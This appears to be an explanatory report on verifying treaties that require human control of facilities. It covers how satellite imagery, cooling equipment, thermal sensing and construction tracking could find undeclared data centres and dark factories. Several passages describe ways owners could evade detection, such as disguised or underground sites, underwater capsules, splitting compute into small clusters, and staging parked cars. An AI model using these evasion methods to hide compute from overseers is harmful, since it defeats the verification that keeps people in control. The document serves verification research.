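# Detecting Undeclared Automated Facilities: Remote Sensing and Challenge Inspection

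## Why declarations miss hidden facilities, and what automation changes

An undeclared facility is a site that its owner must report under an agreement but has kept off the list. Such sites have long been a problem in nuclear and chemical arms control, and in recent years AI policy researchers have studied the same problem for data centres. It would arise under any agreement to keep people in control of critical facilities, whether data centres, power stations, ports or robot factories. An automated facility, also called a lights-out or dark facility, runs its main process with no one on site in control.

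Suppose a treaty requires human operators at every robot factory above a certain size. One member declares forty factories. Inspectors visit all forty, test the stop controls, read the shift records, and find everything in order, with trained operators in each control room. The same member also has an undeclared forty-first factory on an ordinary industrial estate, which runs without human operators. The inspections miss it even though every entry in the declaration is accurate and the inspectors have made no mistakes.

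### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if the things it lists are as described, and complete if it lists everything it should. Inspectors can check correctness by going to the listed places, but to check completeness they have to look for places that the party who wrote the list may have left out on purpose.

Forty clean inspections of declared sites provide almost no information about an undeclared forty-first, because a member that had put its violation elsewhere would be about as likely to pass them as an honest member. If anything, the violator has more reason to keep its declared sites clean. Inspecting the same forty sites more often does not change this.

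Accounting is the main exception. If a member has bought robots that are not in any of its declared factories, or if a declared mine ships more ore than the declared mills receive, the discrepancy suggests an undeclared site. This works only if somebody counts the goods and the member cannot falsify the count.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material peacefully. For its first two decades of inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it concentrated on declared material at declared facilities, one facility at a time. Its legal authority was wider, because the states that drafted the model agreement had rejected a proposal to confine inspection to the material a state reports and had written "all" material instead. The agency changed its practice after 1991, when inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, part of it at a site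 the agency already inspected. In a smaller case, the agency learnt of undeclared plutonium work done in Romania in 1985 only because a later Romanian government reported it.

*IAEA safeguards and detection of undeclared nuclear activities*, a conference paper from the Netherlands Energy Research Foundation, points out that the completeness of a declaration is a problem only where the rules cover everything of a given kind. The agreements with India, Israel and Pakistan apply to specified items, so the agency's findings for those countries cover only those items. The drafters of a treaty on automated factories would face the same choice. Inspectors could verify a treaty that covers only named plants by visiting them, but a treaty that covers every plant above a certain size would also require a search for undeclared ones.

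For 2024, the IAEA concluded for 75 states that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For 61 others with the same two agreements in force (a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access), it could say this only of declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. The figures for 2025, which the EU (2026) cited in a statement to the agency's Board of Governors, were 75 and 63. Nearly three decades after the Board approved the protocol, the agency vouches for the completeness of declarations in little more than half of the states with both agreements. An unfinished evaluation does not imply wrongdoing, but these numbers suggest how slow the work is even when a state cooperates. According to an article in the IAEA's own Bulletin, the agency cannot deal effectively with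 completeness without a high level of cooperation. A state that is hiding a factory will not offer much, so the first hint will usually have to come from outside the inspection system.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make much the same split for AI agreements. They separate showing that declared uses of large computing clusters follow the rules from showing that there are no undeclared uses. They further divide undeclared uses into those in hidden data centres and those in known data centres whose owners do not account for all of the work done there. Both kinds of cheating are possible with factories too. For example, the owner of a declared plant could keep operators in the control room by day and run the plant without them at night.

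### Existence and control

Verifying a suspected automated site means establishing both that it exists and should have been declared, and that it runs without people in control. Evidence for one may have no bearing on the other. A satellite image of a new hall with heavy cooling equipment helps to show that a data centre is there, but the roof looks the same whether or not an operator is inside. The electricity bill does not show whether there is an operator either, because the machines draw power in both cases. Conversely, a former engineer might provide convincing documents about software that runs a production line without human supervision, but not know where the company installed it.

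Whether people control a facility is also a separate question from whether they are present there. *探访“黑灯工厂”* ("Visiting a 'dark factory'"), by Wu and Hong (武 and 洪, 2026) of China's state news agency Xinhua, describes an ore-processing plant of the steel group Ansteel where two large ball mills turn while robots inspect and clean. Staff direct the whole process from a control centre two kilometres away. An inspector at the mill would find an automated facility in the sense used here, since nobody on the premises is in control, even though people are running it remotely. A treaty that required "human control" without saying from where would leave the plant's status open to argument.

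The reverse is just as possible. A hall may be full of technicians who clear jams, change tools and sweep the floor while software determines what to make and when to stop, and nobody in the building has the authority or the means to overrule it. Cars in the car park would then wrongly suggest compliance. The answer to the second question depends on whose commands the machines will carry out, and sensors outside the fence could detect hardly any trace of that.

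### Dark factories in 2025 and 2026

Fully automated factories predate the current interest in them. Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, started its first fully automated line in 2001, and by 2003 its plant near Mount Fuji could run unsupervised for up to a month, according to VnExpress' *No lights, no workers*. The engineering company Siemens defines such a factory as one that requires no on-site personnel, according to the same article. Few of the plants that now carry the label clearly meet that standard.

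The best-known is a phone factory that the electronics company Xiaomi opened in 2024 in Changping, a district of Beijing. New Atlas (2024) quoted Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, as saying that "100% of the key processes are automated", which leaves open who does the work that is not key. BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* goes further and describes the factory as operating without any human workers on site. La Gaceta's *A oscuras y sin empleados*, an Argentine newspaper article that names no sources, places technicians in a control room outside the production area. A group from Tsinghua University (2025) toured the plant in April 2025 and reported that automated maintenance was reducing manual oversight, which implies that some remained. No independent count of the people on site seems to be public.

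Other plants fit the same pattern of few people rather than none:

- At a workshop of Shenyang Machine Tool in north-eastern China, Wu and Hong saw almost nobody at ten in the evening in September 2026, while unmanned carts fed more than ten large machining centres. The company has converted three workshops in this way. Its software also raises an alarm when it recognises an open flame or somebody smoking, a precaution that makes most sense where people still come and go.
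- Xiaomi's car plant has over 700 robots and "few workers in sight", in the words of VnExpress, and All About Industries likewise reports very few workers and engineers at the company's air-conditioner factory in Wuhan.
- Philips makes shavers at Drachten in the Netherlands with 128 robot arms and nine people, who check quality, repair the arms and reprogram the lines for new models, according to La Gaceta.

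Car makers plan plants staffed only by robots but have not yet built them, according to iDNES.cz's *Humanoidní roboti míří do automobilek*. Analysts at Gartner and Warburg Research expect the first fully automated car assembly line by 2030, according to *China steht kurz vor der Eröffnung der ersten Fabrik*, the gaming site MeinMMO's summary of trade-press reports.

Most of this evidence comes from companies and from media that repeat their claims, and both have reasons to make a plant sound emptier than it is. Under a treaty that required human operators, owners would instead have reason to overstate their staff, so today's publicity is a poor guide to what they would disclose. It does suggest that a factory can already run for long stretches with a handful of people, who are much easier to keep quiet than a workforce of thousands.

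Data centres had fewer staff to begin with. Administrators manage the servers remotely, and the people on site mostly guard the building, maintain the cooling and replace failed parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a small facility of 100 H100-equivalents (hardware that performs like 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips) that fits inside a 12-metre container. The people who control its computing work may never have visited it.

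### Four kinds of site

How hard each question is depends on the kind of facility. The entries below for power stations and ports are rough orders of magnitude.

| Kind of site | Size | Power | How ordinary it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | From a 12-metre container to large campuses; 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in about 2,000 m² | About 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, day and night | Large ones have conspicuous cooling plant; small ones look like any commercial building |
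| Robot factory | From one workshop to plants the size of Xiaomi's in Changping, about 81,000 m² | Depends on the product: a foundry needs far more than an assembly line | Much like a staffed factory or a warehouse |
| Power station | From a small building to a square kilometre or more | Supplies power, from under 1 MW to several thousand | Large ones are unmistakable; small hydroelectric plants and generators are not |
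| Port | Hundreds of metres of quay, with a yard behind | Megawatts, rising and falling as cranes work | Unmistakable, and ships have to call there |

Nobody can hide a container port, and a large power station is nearly as hard to conceal because it needs lines to carry its output and usually a supply of fuel or water. Almost all of the difficulty with these sites is finding out who controls them. A data centre is hard to find, and it is also hard to tell who controls it. It packs a great deal of capability into little space, and satellite images reliably identify data centres only above about 10 MW.

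The robot factory falls between them. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* reports that Xiaomi's phone plant has eleven production lines and gives its floor area, which is about forty times the area of that 10 MW data centre. Any commercial satellite can see the plant, but the image does not reveal that it differs from the large sheds around it. Automation is also a weak ground for suspicion because lawful automated plants are common. Wu and Hong report that China alone has more than 56,000 "basic-level" smart factories. Most of these presumably employ plenty of people.

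### Three parts of the task

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the whole job most clearly. Their July 2026 paper on agreements that limit AI by controlling the specialised chips it runs on starts from the principle that a control regime must cover any capacity large enough for a violation. Three things then have to succeed.

1. **Keep monitored capacity compliant.** Chips in known facilities must not do forbidden work. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic watch them, and if doubts remain, the operator can cut the power to the whole building.
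2. **Control new supply.** Every new chip must go from the chip plant into a monitored facility. The authors think this feasible because so few companies matter: one firm in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced lithography machines.
3. **Find hidden capacity.** Chips that already exist, and that nobody declared, must be located and then monitored or dismantled.

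If controls on new supply work, secret stocks can no longer grow, so the search for hidden capacity is needed only when the agreement begins. Otherwise, the search must continue indefinitely.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge the search to be the weakest of the three parts because it has to find sites that nobody has reported, and smaller sites leave fainter traces. Monitoring and supply control deal with chips that somebody already knows about. They acknowledge that they consider only technical feasibility, not law or sovereignty, and do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Their confidence in monitoring and supply control assumes that governments put the full set of measures in place, which none has done.

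They also compared eight existing proposals for AI agreements and verification. Their tables list fifteen types of measure for keeping monitored capacity compliant, eleven for controlling supply and eight for finding hidden capacity. Two of the proposals contain no measures for finding hidden capacity. The tables include challenge inspections, the short-notice visits that a treaty member can demand, only as a way to monitor known facilities, although the Chemical Weapons Convention allows them at any site, declared or not.

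All of this concerns AI chips. Published work on finding undeclared sites covers data centres and weapons plants, and there does not appear to be a detection regime designed for automated factories. The three-part division still helps show where a factory differs. Monitoring would work fairly well, since inspectors can stand in a control room and ask an operator to stop the line. Supply control is poorly suited to factories because many companies make industrial robots, and a dark factory uses mostly the same machinery as a staffed one.

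A secret data centre needs hardware that somebody had to make and ship, but a factory that already has robots may need only new software to run without its operators. No purchase order or delivery would mark the change. The search for hidden capacity would then also have to cover plants that were outside the treaty when it was signed and that look the same from the outside as they did before.

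## Searching satellite images for undeclared buildings

A search for undeclared sites usually begins with satellite images, because a satellite can photograph a country without its consent. Governments have long used their own satellites and other sensors, which treaties call "national technical means", to check compliance with arms agreements. Others had to wait until 1999, when the first commercial satellite with one-metre detail was launched, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021). The IAEA now has its own imagery analysts, and private researchers can buy pictures sharp enough for them to count cars.

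### From a whole country to one building

A search starts with coarse images because they are the cheapest way to cover the area. The resolution of an image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at ten metres, where a 10 MW data centre with a floor area of 2,000 m² fills about 20 pixels. That is enough to notice a new building but not to tell what it is. In the best commercial images, which have a resolution of about 30 centimetres, the same building fills more than 20,000 pixels, and a cooling fan 5.5 metres across is about 18 pixels wide.

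Sharper images cover less ground and cost more. WorldView-3, an American satellite with 31-centimetre resolution, photographs a strip only 13 kilometres wide. Prices run from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. At $15 per square kilometre, photographing all 9.6 million square kilometres of China once would cost about $144 million. A government with its own satellites does not pay by the square kilometre, but it still has to choose where to point them.

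A search also depends on revisit time, the interval between two images of the same place. Fleets of small satellites already photographed the whole planet daily in 2021, and the Federal Foreign Office volume forecast intervals of a few hours soon afterwards. But optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so daily passes over a cloudy region may yield no usable picture for weeks. Synthetic aperture radar sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through most cloud. By 2021 commercial radar satellites could resolve details of 25 to 30 centimetres in their sharpest modes, though only over patches a few kilometres wide.

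The next step is to use algorithms to flag candidates, because analysts cannot review every image. As of 2024, commercial high-resolution satellites photographed millions of square kilometres a day, while one analyst could review only about 100, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. At 100 square kilometres a day, one analyst would need 96,000 working days to look at all of China once. Software can compare a new image with an older one and mark what has changed, or score each building by how closely it resembles known examples. The cover of FAS's *Inspections without Inspectors* (2025) illustrates both methods with radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, in which software marked changes and classified aeroplanes and helicopters. Aircraft are fairly easy to detect and classify because they come in a limited number of shapes and stand in the open at known sites.

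The false alarm rate then determines how much work is left for analysts. If the software wrongly flagged one building in every 100 square kilometres, they would have 96,000 false alarms to examine in China. Reducing that to about a thousand would require a rate of only one false alarm in every 10,000 square kilometres, an area about the size of Lebanon.

Analysts review the flagged places, order sharper images of those they cannot explain, and compare the new images with older ones. Suppose the software marks a fresh clearing outside a provincial town. An analyst rules out a housing estate because there is no street grid, then orders an image at 30-centimetre resolution, which shows a long hall with a row of generators beside it. Archived images show that work began fourteen months earlier. The site is now a candidate, and the analysts can look for permits, deliveries or people who worked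 there.

### Watching a known site and searching a country

Most published successes come from watching sites whose location the analyst already knew, where the analyst has a baseline and only has to look for changes. In a search of a whole country, nearly every building could be a data centre or factory, and almost none are what the analyst is looking for. The FAS study concludes that optical imagery is "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch", partly because even very large ones can look too generic. It describes automated detection of data centres as still "primarily conceptual". No one appears to have published the share of real sites found, or the number of false alarms per thousand square kilometres, for a country-wide search for data centres.

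The nearest thing to such a search is the catalogue of AI data centres kept by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the team learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases, and then uses images to find the exact location. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the team noticed a large area of freshly cleared land in images of the county and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site it had already identified in Indiana. Occasionally, the team finds a site nobody mentioned. While looking for part of a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park, it came across data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

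The catalogue now covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, mostly in the United States. In November 2025, it covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The other 85% was not necessarily hidden, because Epoch had started with the largest sites and was still expanding its search.

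Epoch AI now estimates its coverage at 45%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. The rise shows how much a small team can find with public sources when owners are not hiding anything. It is weaker evidence that such a team could find a treaty violator's facilities, because a violator would issue no press release and file no public permit. Without the news report, Epoch would have had no reason to examine that county in Mississippi.

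### Cooling equipment as the distinguishing feature

Computer chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which a data centre has to remove day and night. In most designs the cooling equipment has to stand outside, around the building or on its roof, where it appears in satellite images as rows of rectangular units with fans on top. Epoch also looks for rows of backup generators along the walls and an electrical substation nearby. None of these three features is enough on its own to identify a data centre, and in China the substation is often inside a separate building. FAS adds that a hall of similar size surrounded only by lorries and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

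Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise names cooling as the likely way to tell data centres from other industrial buildings. It also says that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from those used for other computing.

The signature weakens as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten examined it at three site sizes, using manufacturers' designs and a survey of American commercial buildings.

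| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling outside | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Mostly on very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers: long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few condensers like those of ordinary air conditioning | 43% of US commercial buildings have packaged units of this kind |

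At the largest size, a facility stands out because its cooling equipment is unusual for such a small building. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW of heat. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000 m² hall is unusual. A facility drawing a tenth of the power uses the same equipment as a hotel. At 100 H100-equivalents, there is no unusual equipment to see, so a sharper camera would not help.

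Some large sites also lack the signature. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects such designs to become less viable as chips are packed more densely, but an owner who wanted to avoid notice might accept the extra cost.

### The evidence for the 10 MW limit

The claim that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 MW rests on one small piece of work. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published online a program that identifies which buildings in satellite images are data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. They do not state how many large sites the sample contained or how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data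 centre.

The missing site count and false alarm rate both matter. If the sample had only ten large sites, a program that misses a quarter of such sites would still find all ten about one time in eighteen. With a hundred sites, a program would have the same chance of finding them all only if its true miss rate were about 3%. A program that labelled every building a data centre would also find every site, so a perfect hit rate means little without the false alarm rate.

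The four misses are equally weak evidence that small sites are invisible. A program that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range, or the detection rate could fall gradually as sites get smaller. Cooling equipment provides better support for the 10 MW figure, because sites use a different kind above roughly that size for reasons of cost.

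Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from a single analysis. They argue that it is enough to show that detection is possible at that scale, but not to establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Their estimate also assumes that nobody is hiding the building. If owners do hide their buildings, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think that images or any other method can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect the largest of these to be difficult to conceal.

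### Estimating capacity from the roof

A treaty with a size limit needs an estimate of how much computing a building holds, and cooling equipment gives a rough one. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how the capacity of a unit depends on its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space that it takes up. An analyst counts the units in an image and applies two formulas:

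- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computers draw. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the site's total power to its IT power. Unless it has better information, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

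At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the team counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated the towers' capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit listed their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Most estimates are less exact. A cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it, and an image does not show fan speed. Epoch's estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference values it could obtain, but Epoch tuned the model partly on those values, so the agreement somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. Its further analysis suggests that 80% of estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Under a treaty limit of 10 MW, an estimate of 14 MW would then mean a true value between 10 and 20 MW in four cases out of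 five, and the violation would still be open to dispute.

Misidentifying a cooling unit can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model returned 1.5 gigawatts. The team noticed the mistake because that figure was so implausible for the building, and might have missed an error of 50%.

### What construction reveals

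Analysts can learn the most about a building from satellite images taken before it has a roof. FAS divides the construction of a large data centre into eight stages: site clearing, planning of the data hall, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling and substations, and commissioning. Projects usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so satellites have many chances to photograph them. While the foundations are exposed, an analyst may be able to work out where the rows of computer racks will stand and use this to estimate the data centre's capacity. Once the roof is on, only the equipment outside is visible.

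FAS tested this on a 100 MW data centre that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A May 2024 image of the site showed two fenced yards and white storage units next to a housing development. Khazna did not announce the project until 15 October. A free image from the day before, at ten-metre resolution, already showed the outline of the perimeter and a dark line of disturbed ground. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was the start of a road.

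On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems not to have neared completion until August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images cast doubt on its claim without anyone visiting the site. Khazna had first promised to open in the third quarter of 2025 and later moved the initial phase to December 2026, which fits the images better.

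For an undeclared site, the May 2024 image is more instructive. The work was visible five months before the announcement, but it looked like any other building site in a fast-growing region. There are too many pairs of fenced yards to follow up every one. It is more practical to wait until substations and cooling units appear, then check archived images to see when the work began and what the foundations looked like. Archived images would also help with a building finished before a treaty took effect, if a satellite had photographed it at the right time.

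The second FAS case study concerns Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but in the spring of 2025 campaigners photographed 35 from an aeroplane. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. FAS argues that a satellite image could also have shown the original 35. In both cases, observers would already have known where Colossus was and what the permit allowed. FAS also used background knowledge to estimate that a new substation would supply about 150 MW, because it was as large as a neighbouring one of known capacity. The local utility's announcements confirmed the estimate.

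### Underground and disguised sites

All of these methods work only if the owner leaves the building and its equipment in view. Baker and colleagues expect data centres to be hard to detect if they are underwater or otherwise hidden and their owners keep good security. They add that developers are getting better at spreading AI training over many small clusters. Ten sites of 3 MW each would provide as much computing as one of 30 MW, and each would be no larger than the biggest site Clymer's program missed.

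A violator could build underground, in an old mine or a new cavity, and pass the digging off as mining or civil engineering. Images can show tunnel entrances, heaps of rock and lorry traffic, as they have at Pickaxe Mountain in Iran, but not what is inside. Scher and Thiergart point to geophysical sensing, which intelligence agencies already use to detect underground construction. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealment can suppress geophysical traces too, and they do not estimate how large a site must be for the sensors to detect it.

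Disguising a data centre is probably easier still. Syria enclosed a nuclear reactor in a building that did not look like a reactor, and a data centre needs much less special construction. An owner could put the computers in an existing warehouse or factory where heavy cooling equipment seems natural, such as a food plant with large refrigeration units. The hardware could arrive in ordinary deliveries, and the few people who come and go would attract no attention.

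### Underwater data centres

A data center could also be hidden on the seabed, where seawater would cool it and no roof would be visible. Microsoft kept a sealed capsule of 864 servers underwater off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than one in a hundred servers failed. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial capsules off Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train a large AI model this way, on 100,000 H100-equivalents. It estimates that this would require 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares.

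Satellites would be unlikely to see such a site once it was running. Sunlight does not reach 35 metres down and back with a usable picture, and radar pulses produce almost no return from submerged objects. The remaining possibility is a warm patch on the surface. Teague and colleagues treated a rise of 0.3 °C as the most that natural variation would mask. They then calculated how fast the water has to move to keep the warming below that level, with 200 MW of heat entering a stretch of sea 100 metres wide and mixing through the top 10 metres:

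current = heat ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × temperature rise × width × depth)

current = 200,000,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 metres per second

Open coastal waters usually flow faster than that, so the warm patch would not stand out from the surrounding water. In a calm lake or inlet, the water could warm by 0.7 °C, or by as much as 2.4 °C in summer, when the layers do not mix. The heat is therefore hardest to hide in the sheltered places that seem most suitable for secret building.

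Listening for transformers is slightly more promising. They hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and the study estimates that a floating listening device would have a practical range of 5 to 20 kilometres. The device would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at these frequencies, so somebody would still have to send an underwater vehicle to check the source. Without a right to do so under the treaty, that would be risky.

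Construction and repair are harder to hide. About 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the study assumes that a similarly small group of shipyards could make the capsules. Around 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cable that such a site requires. These ships carry transponders, and radar satellites can spot a ship whose transponder has been switched off.

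Large training runs also need frequent attention. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. The operator of an underwater site would have to install a lot of spare equipment or keep sending ships, which satellites can see. Teague and colleagues conclude that cheating with underwater sites is possible but much harder than with underground or disguised ones.

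These are order-of-magnitude calculations, and no one has tested them at sea. The argument about repairs applies mainly to training. A site that only ran trained models could tolerate failed machines more easily, because each copy of a model uses a small part of the hardware. A state that laid its cables before the treaty took effect would have avoided the stage at which detection is most likely.

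### What an automated factory shows

Analysts can recognise a data centre by the equipment it needs, but an automated factory differs from an ordinary one mainly in the absence of people. Published guides to satellite images do not cover how to tell the two kinds of factory apart, and no one appears to have tested whether an analyst could.

The most obvious clue that a plant might be running without workers would be steady lorry traffic but few cars, no staff buses and no canteen. However, a dark factory would also look like a warehouse, and an analyst who followed the FAS rule about lorries and loading bays would probably classify it as one. Having few cars on site could also have an innocent explanation, such as a nearby railway station, a night shift or a public holiday. FAS itself treats vehicles as a weak sign, since they show only that staff are probably on site.

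Change at a single plant would be better evidence. If lorries kept coming to an established factory for a year while its car park gradually emptied, automation would be a reasonable guess. An analyst needs sharp images to count cars, and each image shows only one moment of one shift. FAS puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars, so a weekly series over a year would cost from about five thousand dollars to a few hundred thousand. This is affordable for a short list of suspect plants, but covering all of China's 56,000 "basic-level" smart factories weekly would require nearly three million images a year.

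Even a convincing series would not show who controls the machines. If a plant is run remotely, like Ansteel's, the operators would park elsewhere and their cars would not appear in images of the plant. An owner who knew that analysts were counting cars could also defeat the method by parking a few dozen old ones outside.

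## Power use and waste heat

An owner can disguise a building or fill its car park with old cars, but the machines inside still need electricity and produce heat that must leave the building. Nearly all of a data centre's electricity becomes heat, as does most of an assembly line's. In some other factories, such as aluminium smelters, some of the energy stays in the product.

A 10 MW data centre with a floor area of 2,000 m² has to get rid of this much:

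10,000,000 W ÷ 2,000 m² = 5,000 W per square metre

Peak sunlight delivers about 1,000 W per square metre. If the roof had to radiate all of the data centre's heat, it would reach about 280 °C, and a thermal-imaging satellite could easily distinguish it from nearby buildings. Real roofs stay far cooler because the cooling system carries the heat away in air or water.

### Where the heat goes

Suppose the air leaves the cooling units 10 °C warmer than it entered. The fans then have to move this much air:

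airflow = heat ÷ (density of air × heat capacity × temperature rise)

airflow = 10,000,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1,000 × 10) ≈ 830 cubic metres per second

Warm air from a facility's cooling units rises, mixes with the wind and soon becomes hard to measure, even from the ground. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes a study of four sites near Phoenix that drew between 36 and 169 MW. Researchers drove cars with temperature sensors upwind and downwind of each site at the same time. The air left the cooling units 8 to 14 °C warmer than the surroundings, but the air downwind was on average only 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than the air upwind. The largest difference was 2.2 °C, and the researchers could detect the effect up to about 500 metres away.

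A satellite is worse placed than the cars to detect waste heat. Its thermal sensor measures infrared radiation from surfaces, at wavelengths where air is nearly transparent, so it records the temperature of the roof, the fan housings and the ground but almost nothing of the warm air above them. Cooling towers give the sensor even less to detect because they evaporate water, which carries away most of the heat as vapour.

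### Thermal sensors and their pixels

A sensor also averages the temperature over each pixel. The American Landsat 8 and 9 satellites provide free thermal images with pixels about 100 metres wide. The British company SatVu sells images with 3.5-metre pixels, according to its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026). The table shows roughly what each would record if the roof of the 2,000 m² data centre were 10 °C warmer than its surroundings.

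| Source of data | Pixel width | How much the building fills | Warming in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA global temperature data | 500 m | Less than 1% of a pixel | 0.1 °C |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | About 100 m | A fifth of a pixel | 2 °C |
| SatVu | 3.5 m | About 160 pixels | 10 °C |

Sharper images again cover less ground. One SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometres, so photographing all of China once would take 600,000 scenes. The two Landsat satellites together pass over a place every eight days. USGS, the American agency that runs them, warns that heavy cloud can block the readings and that tall buildings and trees can distort them. SatVu advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", which is hard to reconcile with the USGS warning about cloud.

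SatVu, which sells satellite images, also claims that its images show when a data centre starts operating, often before the owner announces it. It gives no error rates, but it does give an example. Its image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, shows which parts of the electrical yard are warm, though an AI data centre could produce the same picture.

Sunshine also makes thermal images hard to interpret, because on a clear day a dark roof can become much hotter than the air without any machines beneath it, and wind can cool it within minutes. HAQAST (2025), a NASA air-quality team, examined a Landsat 8 image of one data centre in Atlanta and found it visibly warmer than the surrounding infrastructure. A comparison with a warehouse that has the same kind of roof would be more useful for a search.

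Analysts can easily confuse the two sources of heat, as a recent dispute shows. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) used twenty years of NASA data to estimate that data centres warm the surrounding land by about 2 °C on average and 9 °C at most. Fortune (2026) reported that the effect reached 10 kilometres from the sites. If waste heat were the cause, even coarse satellite data could help find data centres.

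Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, argues that waste heat did not cause the warming. Most of the sites drew only 10 to 20 MW, he notes, and operators raise the load gradually, whereas the data showed abrupt warming. In his view, the concrete roofs and car parks are enough to explain it. Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which serves the data centre industry, but a simple calculation supports him. Spread over a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres, 20 MW comes to 0.06 W per square metre, about one three-thousandth of average sunlight. The paper that reported the warming had not yet passed peer review when Fortune covered it. Its data may show only the construction of a large building, which an analyst could see more easily in an ordinary photograph.

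Thermal images taken at night avoid much of the interference from the sun's heat, which fades after dark. A roof that is still warm just before dawn probably has a source of heat underneath. But water, concrete and asphalt also cool slowly, and a heated warehouse stays warm all night, so a warm roof is only a reason to look more closely.

### The test at Yongbyon

The best independent test of thermal images comes from North Korea's nuclear centre at Yongbyon, where analysts know what the buildings are and can use other evidence to tell whether they are running. *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies' Beyond Parallel project, used 29 Landsat images taken between January 2022 and March 2024. The team converted the images into surface temperatures, adjusted for the season, and compared the results with UN reports,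 ordinary satellite images and interviews.

One target was the 5 MWe reactor, named for its electrical output, which produces about 25 MW of heat, two and a half times as much as the data centre in the example. Beyond Parallel lists eight months with a strong heat pattern at this reactor or at a newer one beside it. In seven other months, the pattern was weak although at least one reactor was running. In February 2023 there was no recognisable pattern, but an ordinary image from three days earlier showed water coming out of the reactor's discharge pipe. Landsat therefore gave a clear signal in only about half of these months, even though the analysts knew exactly where to look.

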